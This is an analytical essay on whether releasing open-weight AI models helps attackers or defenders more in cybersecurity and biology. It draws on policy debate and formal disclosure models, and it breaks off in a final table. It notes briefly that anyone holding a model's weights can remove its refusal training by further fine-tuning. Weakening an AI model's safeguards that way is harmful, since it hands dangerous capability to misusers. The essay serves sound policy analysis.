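# Open-Weight AI Release and the Offense-Defense Balance in Cybersecurity and Biology

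## Open weights and the balance between attack and defense

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Once a developer publishes them, both defenders and attackers of computer networks or public health can use the model, and nobody can take it back. Whether publication does more good than harm depends in large part on the offense-defense balance, which compares how much harm a given increase in capability lets attackers do with how much it lets defenders prevent. The balance may differ between fields. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and fix software flaws. In biology, a defense against a new pathogen may take years to build, and a single failure can kill a very large number of people.

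### The dispute of July 2026

AI companies argued publicly over restricting open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On July 24 a group of companies opposed restrictions in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's first copy of the letter had 25 signatories, and by August 3 more than 270 had signed.

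Most of the letter is about economics, and none of it mentions biology. The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Their security argument is shorter. They said that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks, and that open models let many separate teams look for vulnerabilities and repair them. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms."

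Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed the letter. In a post that Anthropic published on July 27, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses. He rejected two claims he found in the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely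 available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. He asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and said the tests should determine whether open models add risk.

The second claim Amodei argues against is somewhat stronger than anything in the letter. The signatories wrote that defenders need comparable models and that open ones "broaden defensive capability," but not that defenders always gain more. Their opposition to restrictions does need something close to that claim, at least for cybersecurity. Amodei gave no cyber example, and his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had even allowed that the balance in cyber "may be more tractable," with some hope that defense could keep up given enough investment. So the signatories could be right about software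 while Amodei is right about biological viruses. The case for demanding demonstrated harms also depends heavily on the domain. Cyberattacks are frequent and most are survivable, so a government can watch the losses and adjust its rules, whereas in biology the first clear demonstration might be a pandemic.

Each side had money at stake. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms such as Nvidia. Anthropic, on the other side, sells access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charged that the company would still ban everything that makes such models good. These interests are a reason to check both arguments against evidence, but they have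 no bearing on factual questions such as how fast anyone can make a vaccine.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Developers can release AI models with different degrees of openness. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. With an open-weight model, according to Brookings, the developer publishes the weights but not the methods that produced them. With an open-source model, the developer also publishes the training code and information about the training data. For misuse, the distinction between closed and open-weight models matters most, because a person with the weights can already run the model privately and change it.

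Open weights have considerable benefits. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to a supplier, and no supplier can alter or discontinue it. Researchers can study its internal workings, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. But the developer permanently loses some controls. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, cut off users and withdraw the model, and open release removes all of these abilities. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it with further training. Evaluators who do this to find out how dangerous a model could become call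 it malicious fine-tuning.

Developers cannot fully withdraw a model once they have released its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites can delete a model, which is a real obstacle for casual users. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Developers can also publish a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone adopt it. A company therefore cannot undo a mistaken release, whereas it can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by releasing it the next year, with the loss of a year's benefits.

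### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. A dangerous answer from a model is little evidence of uplift by itself, since the same answer may be in a textbook. Researchers measure uplift by giving some participants the model and others only, say, an internet connection, and comparing the results. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic's measurements suggested by mid-2025 that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

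The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models, tools and knowledge. If a rival's equally capable open model is already available, a second one adds little. Substitutes, meaning other ways to get the same capability, also include stealing a closed model's weights and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

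Some groups can find substitutes for a closed model more easily than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and scattered defenders. In its baseline, which rests on assumed rates, a sophisticated adversary without access to a closed model finds a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and a defender after about 1.43 years. After one year, the chance of still lacking the capability is 39 percent for sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent for defenders, so immediate release would help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. An opportunistic attacker has almost no substitute and so gains nearly the full uplift from release. The effect of release therefore depends heavily on whether the harm in a domain comes mainly from professionals, who would have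 got the tool anyway, or from amateurs.

Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in using marginal risk to guide policy. Each release in a series may be judged acceptable because it adds only a little risk to the one before, while the total risk rises to a level that nobody would have accepted in a single step.

### How defense works in software and in biology

When someone finds and reports a software flaw, the program's maintainers write a fix, called a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Every organization that runs the program then has to install it. Attackers can exploit two delays in this process. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its reaching users. In an open-source project, anyone can read the changed code during this gap and work out which flaw it closes. The patch lag is the time an organization takes to install an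 available fix. A capable model can speed up the search for flaws and the writing of patches, but it helps less when a hospital cannot take its machines offline to install them. Bengio and colleagues list several ways organizations can limit the damage while they wait, including dividing a network into segments to isolate infected machines and keeping offline backups from which to rebuild without paying a ransom.

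Biological defense begins before any outbreak, with efforts to keep dangerous material from people who would misuse it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, though Amodei noted in January that no US federal rule required it, and he cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. If a pathogen does get out, health authorities have to detect it and contain it through contact tracing and quarantine. Stockpiled drugs or vaccines help if they work against the pathogen. If they don't, researchers must develop a countermeasure and test it in people, manufacturers must produce it in bulk, and health services must deliver it to a large part of the population. This may take years. AI may shorten the design stage considerably, but trials, manufacturing and delivery are physical work.

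In both domains, a defense protects people only once someone has put it in place, and Commey's model includes this. But a finished software patch can be copied to a million machines with almost no effort, while a vaccine has to go out dose by dose as the pathogen spreads from person to person. Amodei claims there is an imbalance between attack and defense in biology because the agent spreads on its own, while the response needs large numbers of people to organize very quickly. The contrast between the two domains is not perfect, since some malicious programs also spread by themselves and some organizations never install the patch. It also doesn't have to be permanent. Ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, better protective equipment and vaccines that developers can adapt quickly would all move the balance toward defense, and Amodei wants AI to help build them. He expects prevention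 to remain the main protection until they exist.

Amodei also fears amateurs in particular. Someone able to produce a pandemic agent today is likely to have a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose, and few such people want to kill at random. A model that guides an untrained person through the work could give this ability to people without the temperament that usually accompanies it. He thinks the best objection is that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, or may find disease unattractive as a weapon because it cannot be aimed and may infect the attacker. He considers that flimsy protection, but testing a model cannot settle the question because it depends on how people behave.

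### Where the verdict flips

The case for releasing a weak model is easy. It gives attackers nothing they lack, and everyone else gets a free tool. As capability rises, the benefits grow and so does the harm, and at some level the harm may overtake. That level is the break-even capability: the capability in a given domain at which the expected harm of open release equals its expected benefit. Commey sets out the security side of the account, for a chosen period, as a comparison between two quantities:

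φ_D · ΔC_D  and  φ_S · ΔC_S + φ_O · ΔC_O + I

Each ΔC is the capability that release adds to one group: defenders (D), sophisticated adversaries (S) or opportunistic attackers (O). Each φ converts a unit of that capability into harm prevented or harm done, and I is the expected harm from being unable to recall the weights. Release improves security as long as the left side is larger. A full assessment would also count the ordinary benefits, such as cheaper research and private hosting, on the left side. In biology, φ_D may be small over a year or two, because defenders can turn little of what they learn from a model into deployed protections in that time, while φ_O may be very large.

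Whether releasing a model does more good than harm can depend on its capability and on which effects are counted, as a worked example shows. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing them would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these came from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. (An added chance of 0.1 percent would give 30,000 deaths; his total needs about 0.3 percent, or a deadlier pandemic.) Such harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for most of the expected total. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the everyday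 benefits of openness were as large, so on those terms release would do more harm than good.

Greenblatt still judged release at this capability level probably beneficial on balance, because he expected open models to help outside researchers reduce the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI, which he considered a greater danger. He declined to campaign for release because of the deaths it would cause. He thought release would probably become harmful on balance once models could speed up research into new biological weapons, and he was more confident that it would be harmful once they could significantly speed up AI research. Much better biodefense could eventually remove the biological risk, so release might then become beneficial again.

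Skill at finding software flaws and skill at growing viruses have no shared unit, so a common scale is needed to say that the break-even level is lower in biology than in cyber. General AI progress can provide that scale. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The break-even level for each domain can then be defined as the score, or the generation of models, at which open release becomes harmful because of that domain. A lower level in biology means that an earlier generation of models reaches it.

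The comparison matters because developers release whole models, so a model released for its coding ability also brings any knowledge of virology it contains. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. In cyber, too, open models trail the closed frontier by months. If both skills rise together, the domain with the lower break-even level may determine whether the model should be released at all, even if it would still do more good than harm in the other domain.

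Large enough gains in software security could in principle outweigh a small added risk of a pandemic, so the size of each loss matters as much as the order in which a model crosses the danger thresholds in the two domains. A developer might also remove the dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that steers what a model learns about a hazardous subject into a separate module, so that one training run yields versions with and without that knowledge. If the separation held up against people who have the weights and want to restore what is missing, a company could release a model with the coding skill but without the virology knowledge, and each domain could have its own release threshold.

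## What theory says about sharing knowledge with attackers and defenders

Computer scientists, lawyers and strategists argued about publishing dangerous knowledge long before anyone could download a capable AI model. Their usual example was a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want. Publishing the details helps both the people who would fix the flaw and those who would exploit it. The resulting theories depend on assumptions about what defenders can do with what they learn, and those assumptions fit some targets much better than others.

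### When easier searching helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) showed that, under standard assumptions, making source code public helps attackers and defenders equally. Advocates of open-source software used to say that if enough people read the code, someone will spot every flaw, while their opponents replied that attackers can read it too.

His model comes from reliability engineering. Testers find the most conspicuous bugs first, so the remaining ones are harder and harder to trigger. Suppose that bug i makes a random test fail with a small probability Eᵢ. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), and the failure rate after t tests is the sum over all the bugs:

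Σ Eᵢ · e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

K depends on how good the code was at the start. The approximation holds for large programs over a wide range of t, so a program needs about ten times as much testing to fail a tenth as often. If the owner hides the source code, every bug becomes λ times harder to find. An attacker's test is then λ times less likely to hit any given bug. But the defenders' t tests also find only as many bugs as t/λ tests would have found with the source open, so more bugs remain. The failure rate becomes (1/λ) · K/(t/λ), which is K/t again.

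An open-weight model that makes bugs easier to find for everyone would be the same case in reverse, and in the long run it would favor neither side. In the short run it would favor attackers, because defenders tested today's software before the model existed. If the model makes bugs ten times easier to find, Anderson's formula implies that an attacker's test succeeds ten times as often on the day of release. Defenders then need 0.9t new tests with the model to bring the rate back to K/t, though they may run these quickly. This is an argument for a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) similarly suggests that the developers of the most advanced models could use them to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. It adds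 that biotechnology may favor attackers so greatly that even a better model would not be enough for defense.

Some evidence for this pattern comes from ordinary software vulnerabilities. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those disclosed only to a limited group. Public disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. But in a summary for LSE, the researchers report that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities also ended sooner. They infer that public disclosure sped up countermeasures too.

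Anderson thought real systems were asymmetrical. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), he complained that people had read his theorem as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones, when he was more interested in what breaks the symmetry. Some vendors keep quiet about bugs until publicity forces them to act, and one spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Very large programs also favor the attacker. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, and so has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of having removed the one the attacker found.

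The proof also assumes that bugs disappear as fast as testers find them. This assumption fails in biology, where discovering that people would be susceptible to an altered virus does not make them less susceptible. Until someone develops and delivers a countermeasure, more searching by defenders does not lower the attacker's chances, so nothing offsets the attacker's gain from an easier search.

### Whether attackers can rehearse

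Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, resolves this contradiction by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. Open-source advocates assume that disclosure tells attackers little they could not find out themselves, improves the design of defenses and spreads those defenses to other users. When all of this is true, disclosure improves security. An army that publishes a map of its minefield weakens its security, because the enemy learns a great deal and the army learns almost nothing.

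The two professions differ mainly because attacks on computers are easy to repeat. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser. But if he survives, or his friends hear him fall, nobody will fall into it again. Attackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times and tell each other what they learned, so the owner has to assume that they know about any hidden defenses. The security specialist Dave Aitel thought this was true of all software, since anyone with a copy can attack it as often as necessary. In an exchange on a mailing list, *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire answered that an attacker may not be able to keep returning to a program that runs on someone else's system. The control software of a particular power station might be an example.

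Biology looks more like the minefield by this test. Each attempt to make a pathogen takes materials and weeks of skilled work, and an attacker cannot find out how well it spreads among people without beginning the attack. Attackers learn slowly from failed attempts, so keeping a working method secret is valuable. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work would make secrecy less valuable, because its user could learn from it what would otherwise take many failures.

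Swire also considers who the defenders are. An army can tell its own soldiers where the mines are and order them to act on the information. Disclosure to everyone helps more when there are many independent users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when no authority can put the defenses in place. Software fits this description, since millions of organizations run it and have to maintain it themselves. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are far fewer and easier to identify. A company could check who they are and give many of them access to a closed model, so defenders in biology lose less than defenders in software when the weights stay private. They would still lose something, because these checks will probably miss good researchers at small or poorly connected institutions.

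### More searching can help attackers first and defenders later

Anderson's result concerns how hard the search is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask instead what happens when both sides put more effort into it. They model the hunt for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a program's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, and that the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are measured in expected discoveries. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is

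min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has ten vulnerabilities and both sides make equal efforts, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker gains at first because the two sides find different flaws, but loses that advantage as the defender finds nearly all of them.

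With equal effort, attackers continue to gain from better search tools until each side can find half of all the vulnerabilities, and only then start to lose ground. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla doubted that defensive bug-hunting was worth much, because attackers were unlikely to find the same flaws. His argument fits the case where defenders find only a small share of the flaws. If a program has a thousand vulnerabilities and defenders find ten, they spoil only 1 percent of the attacker's discoveries. Better search tools could therefore make matters worse at first, and the same improvement could help or hurt defenders depending on what share of the vulnerabilities each side can already find.

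Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear during the search. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender. They suggest that highly optimized tools may find more of the same bugs than human testers do. Two sides running the same downloaded model might find many of the same bugs. The second assumption favors the defender, because programmers keep adding code that can contain new flaws. For defense to win in the long run, defenders would have to find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones arrive, which is at least conceivable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, without reaching an overall verdict. Lohn does think that defenders working at the scale AI allows may be able to find and fix most flaws, and that AI may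 help them build more systems that are provably secure.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where a defender with enough troops can eventually hold the whole border. They give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. First, fully covering any one route of attack reduces the attacker's success there to about zero. Second, the defender can cover every route with a feasible level of effort. Third, the attacker can exploit gaps until every route is covered. Fourth, an attacker who fails on every route fails overall. Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition, because some interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them without their getting in each other's way. If both sides double the number of missiles they fire, twice as many get through.

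Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but the conditions would fail if each possible pathogen is a separate route of attack. Knowing about a pathogen does not cover it. That would require getting an effective drug or vaccine into most of the population, and no one can develop and stockpile countermeasures for every possible pathogen. As long as defense depends on a separate product for each threat, biology is closer to missile defense than to the search for software bugs, and there may be no later stage at which the advantage passes to the defender.

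Contagion also makes the gaps more harmful. The zero-day model adds up the attacker's finds, which is reasonable when each one leads to a limited loss, but a contagious pathogen may need to get through only once. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculates that if 3,000 people were able to end civilization and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median time to catastrophe would be 231 years. With 30,000 people, it would be 23 years. The inputs are assumptions, and people who got the ability from a model might be more or less inclined to use it than trained biologists are. But the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of capable people, which open release would increase.

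### Whether a fix exists and what it costs to spread

The question of whether AI developers should adopt practices from software security came up in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure," which in software means telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also used the language of software security, arguing that malicious people would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. One of two students who reproduced GPT-2 pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

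Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work in software for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. To judge how much publication helps attackers, they ask who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publishing weights adds people who could not have paid to train the model to this group. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is one answer to the problem that a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one.

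Software and biology differ sharply on two of the questions Shevlane and Dafoe ask about defenders, which are whether an effective fix exists and how much it costs to distribute. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Some viruses have no comparable fix, and they cite HIV, for which there is still no vaccine. Where a vaccine does exist, it costs far more to distribute than a patch.

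Their other examples show that software is unusual. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear research helps defenders even less, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Biology falls somewhere between locks and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells can help a vaccine developer, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be justified where an effective treatment could follow in reasonable time.

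They conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI tends to exploit social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. This reasoning does not extend easily to a model that finds bugs in code, because the target is software again and the model, unlike a research paper, can write the patch as well as reveal the flaw. On their two questions, then, the companies that signed the July 2026 letter have a good case for well-maintained software, and Amodei has a good case for viruses.

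### Clean air and old machines

The contrast between a removable flaw and a permanent susceptibility is weakest where biology has built-in protections and where machines cannot be patched.

An air filter removes particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so a building's owner can install one before anyone has identified a threat. This changes the structure of the problem that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, because defenders can cover a short list of ways that pathogens spread instead of an endless list of pathogens. They could conceivably cover one of those ways completely. People remain as susceptible to infection as before but breathe in fewer pathogens.

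Filtration is a partial fix under Shevlane and Dafoe's first question, since people also infect each other by touch and in places without filters. It resembles replacing locks under their second question, because somebody has to buy the equipment and install it in one building after another. A downloaded model can do little of that work. Filtration could therefore raise the break-even capability in biology after years of construction, but that prospect is a poor reason to release a dangerous model now.

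Industrial equipment is the difficult case in cyber. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have a significant advantage against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, because its software can stay unpatched for years or decades. Some systems have to run without interruption, some depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, and some work only with a particular old version. Chrome, which receives frequent updates, is much more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a hacker could switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes to create power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

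The zero-day model can be extended to cover such equipment. Suppose that a fraction u of the flaws the defender finds remain usable because nobody can install the fix. If both sides make the same effort x, up to the total of N flaws, the attacker ends up with

x · (1 − (1 − u) · x/N)

usable flaws. When u is zero this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's original result. When u is 0.3 and the program has ten flaws, the attacker still has three after both sides have found everything. And when u is one half or more, the turning point disappears: more searching by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws. In biology u is close to one in the first months of an outbreak. For an old industrial controller it may stay close to one until the owner replaces the machine.

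Still, the owner of an unpatchable machine has options that a population facing a virus lacks. Lohn points out that defenders design the environment in which cyber conflict takes place. They can isolate machines, keep backups, restrict who may give a machine commands, and preserve a way to run the plant by hand. These precautions don't remove the flaw, but they limit the damage an attacker can do if the owner has taken them. Quarantine is the nearest biological equivalent, and separating people disrupts a society far more than disconnecting a pump disrupts a water company. Lohn also warns that automation could erode the option of manual control, as operators lose the skills for it or manufacturers stop providing the means.

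### A rule for what should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, should spread widely if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could be catastrophic. Many ordinary hacking tools probably help attackers more than defenders but can do only limited damage, so they don't meet the second condition for restriction.

The authors apply the rule to parts of cyber as well as to biology. Like Amodei, they expect biological defenses to lag behind new threats, and they put attacks on critical infrastructure in the same category because of patch lag. Within cyber, the same model may favor defense when it is used to find browser bugs and offense when it is aimed at an old water-treatment plant. The case for a higher release threshold in cyber therefore depends on how much harm attackers could do through equipment that nobody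 can patch, and on whether its owners have isolated it.

Infrastructure attacks satisfy the first condition more clearly than the second. Losing large transformers for years could be catastrophic for a region, but the damage does not spread from one transformer to the next as an infection would, and a utility with manual controls and spare parts can limit the loss. A pandemic agent meets both conditions much more easily.

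The rule is also hard to apply over time because it treats a technology as favoring either attackers or defenders, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the advantage can shift as both sides get better at searching. A bug-finding model could deserve restriction in one year and wide release a few years later, once defenders can find most of the flaws in their software and get the fixes installed. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such shifts are easy to bring about for weapons of mass destruction. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War program to intercept nuclear missiles, which failed to produce an impermeable defense despite heavy investment.

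## A break-even calculation for cyber and biological capability

Theories of disclosure describe how software and biology differ, but they do not identify the level of capability at which release becomes harmful. That level depends on how much attackers and defenders would each gain, which almost nobody has measured. Commey's model, first published in July 2026, helps show which quantities matter most. Its inputs are assumptions, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to publish a particular system.

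### What release adds to each group

In the break-even model, a developer has already trained a dual-use system and chooses among four policies. It can control access, give selected defenders the system first and publish it later, publish the weights immediately with safeguards such as refusal training, or publish them immediately with almost no safeguards. Under the third policy, some casual users will not manage or bother to remove the safeguards.

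If the developer controls access, everyone else looks for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if sophisticated attackers would succeed through theft at a rate of 0.2 a year, through distillation at 0.3 and through a rival's release at 0.45, their combined rate is 0.95. The paper uses 0.95 as its baseline for these attackers, but the three separate rates are invented here. The baseline rate is 0.70 for defenders, since a small utility or a volunteer maintainer may have fewer routes, and close to zero for opportunistic attackers.

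Open release gives every group the capability immediately. The capability it adds to a group by time t is the usefulness of the model to that group, q, multiplied by the chance that the group would still have lacked it:

ΔC = q · e^(−λt)

In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to sophisticated attackers (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). Over one year, release still adds more to defenders (0.47) than to attackers (0.43).

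That ordering can easily reverse. Commey gives a case in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, so release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. In another case, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders but still gain more from release because the model is five times as useful to them.

The model then multiplies each gain by its weight, φ, and compares the harm prevented with the harm done. The irreversibility cost, I, excludes ordinary misuse because the attackers' terms already include it.

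### When faster attackers favor release

People who favor open release often argue that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway. Commey works out when that argument holds. If the developer publishes the weights, sophisticated attackers have them from the first day, so the rate at which they find substitutes, λ_S, makes no difference. But under controlled access, these attackers do more harm the faster they find substitutes, so control loses some of its advantage as λ_S rises.

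In the simplest version of the model, harm is proportional to attackers' capability. Let Ψ be the welfare from open release minus the welfare from control, α the harm done per unit of capability, and ρ the rate at which the analyst discounts the future. Then

Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + (α · q_S / ρ) · λ_S / (λ_S + ρ)

Ψ(0) is the balance if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. The second term grows with their speed, but it cannot exceed α · q_S / ρ, which is all the discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Suppose release begins at a disadvantage equal to a fraction θ of that maximum. It overtakes control when the attackers' rate reaches

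λ_S* = ρ · θ / (1 − θ)

With the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year and a θ of 0.7, release is the better choice if attackers find substitutes in less than about 15 months on average (a rate above 0.82 a year). With a θ of 0.9, the average wait would have to be under four months.

There is no such threshold in two situations. If Ψ(0) is positive, release is better no matter how slow the attackers are. This could be true of a model with large everyday benefits and little potential for misuse. If the initial disadvantage is larger than the maximum, so that θ exceeds 1, control is better even when every sophisticated attacker already has an equivalent model. Commey notes that severe opportunistic misuse or a large irreversibility cost can produce this result.

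Biology may well be in that second situation if Amodei is right that the main danger comes from amateurs. A foreign intelligence service that already has a comparable model does the same harm whether or not this one is released, but amateurs get the model only if it is released.

### How much the assumptions decide

The numerical version of the model compares all four policies and penalizes a large capability gap in the attackers' favor disproportionately more than a small one. With the baseline inputs in the July version, the best policy is to give defenders the model 1.72 years before the public. It scores −1.067, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and release with minimal safeguards scores −1.955. The units have no meaning outside the model, so only the ranking is informative.

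Commey then varied eleven inputs together, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Release with safeguards was best in 43.8 percent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 32.1 percent, controlled access in 15.9 percent and release with minimal safeguards in 8.2 percent. These shares cannot be read as probabilities, because nobody has shown that every part of the ranges is equally likely.

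The scan is more useful for showing which inputs change the choice. Controlled access was best at 25.7 percent of the points in the quarter with the slowest sophisticated attackers and at 11.4 percent in the quarter with the fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect, with control best at 0.8 percent of the points in the quarter with the least misuse and at 38.4 percent in the quarter with the most. Over these ranges, the harm amateurs would do therefore affects the case for control more than the speed of sophisticated attackers does, although the paper's title asks whom withholding delays. Distributed defense also matters. Release with safeguards was best at 27.8 percent of the points in the quarter where wide participation added least to protection and at 59.0 percent in the quarter where it added most.

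The shares also depend heavily on the bounds the analyst picks. When Commey repeated the scan, controlled access was best at only 6.25 percent of the points with narrower ranges and at 30.4 percent with wider ones. For release with minimal safeguards, the share rose from 0.6 percent to 16.6 percent. A supporter of either policy could therefore make that policy look best much more often by choosing different bounds, without changing the model. An October revision also varied the size of the ordinary benefits and concluded that the ranking depends on benefits and rare large losses as much as on the speed of substitution.

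Release also becomes less attractive if defenders need more time than sophisticated attackers to put published weights to use, which could happen with very large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for running Kimi K3, and few small hospitals own close to that many.

Safeguarded release does well in these results partly because the baseline assumes that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. Deterring that much would be a considerable achievement against ordinary cybercrime, but it is much less reassuring in biology, where the remaining 38 percent could include an attempt by someone capable of starting a pandemic.

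### One equation applied to both domains

The following example uses the same approach to compare break-even levels. It is illustrative, and its weights and results are not taken from Commey's paper. Let c be the general capability of a model, on a single scale for both domains. Take a period of one year and keep the substitution rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for defenders and zero for opportunists. Set the other benefits of release, after subtracting any irreversibility cost, to 1. Defensive value grows in proportion to c. Harm grows with c squared, on the assumption that a better model increases both the number of attackers who succeed and the damage each one does. Release breaks even when

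1 + φ_D · e^(−0.70) · c = (φ_S · e^(−0.95) + φ_O) · c²

For cyber, suppose the weights are 3 for defense, 1 for sophisticated attackers and 0.6 for opportunists. The equation becomes 1 + 1.49c = 0.99c², and its positive solution is about 2.0. For biology, suppose defenders can do little within a year and amateurs can do a great deal, so the weights are 0.2 for defense, 1 for sophisticated attackers and 3 for amateurs. The equation becomes 1 + 0.10c = 3.39c², and its positive solution is about 0.56.

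| Case | Defense weight | Sophisticated weight | Opportunistic weight | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, fast patching | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.01 |
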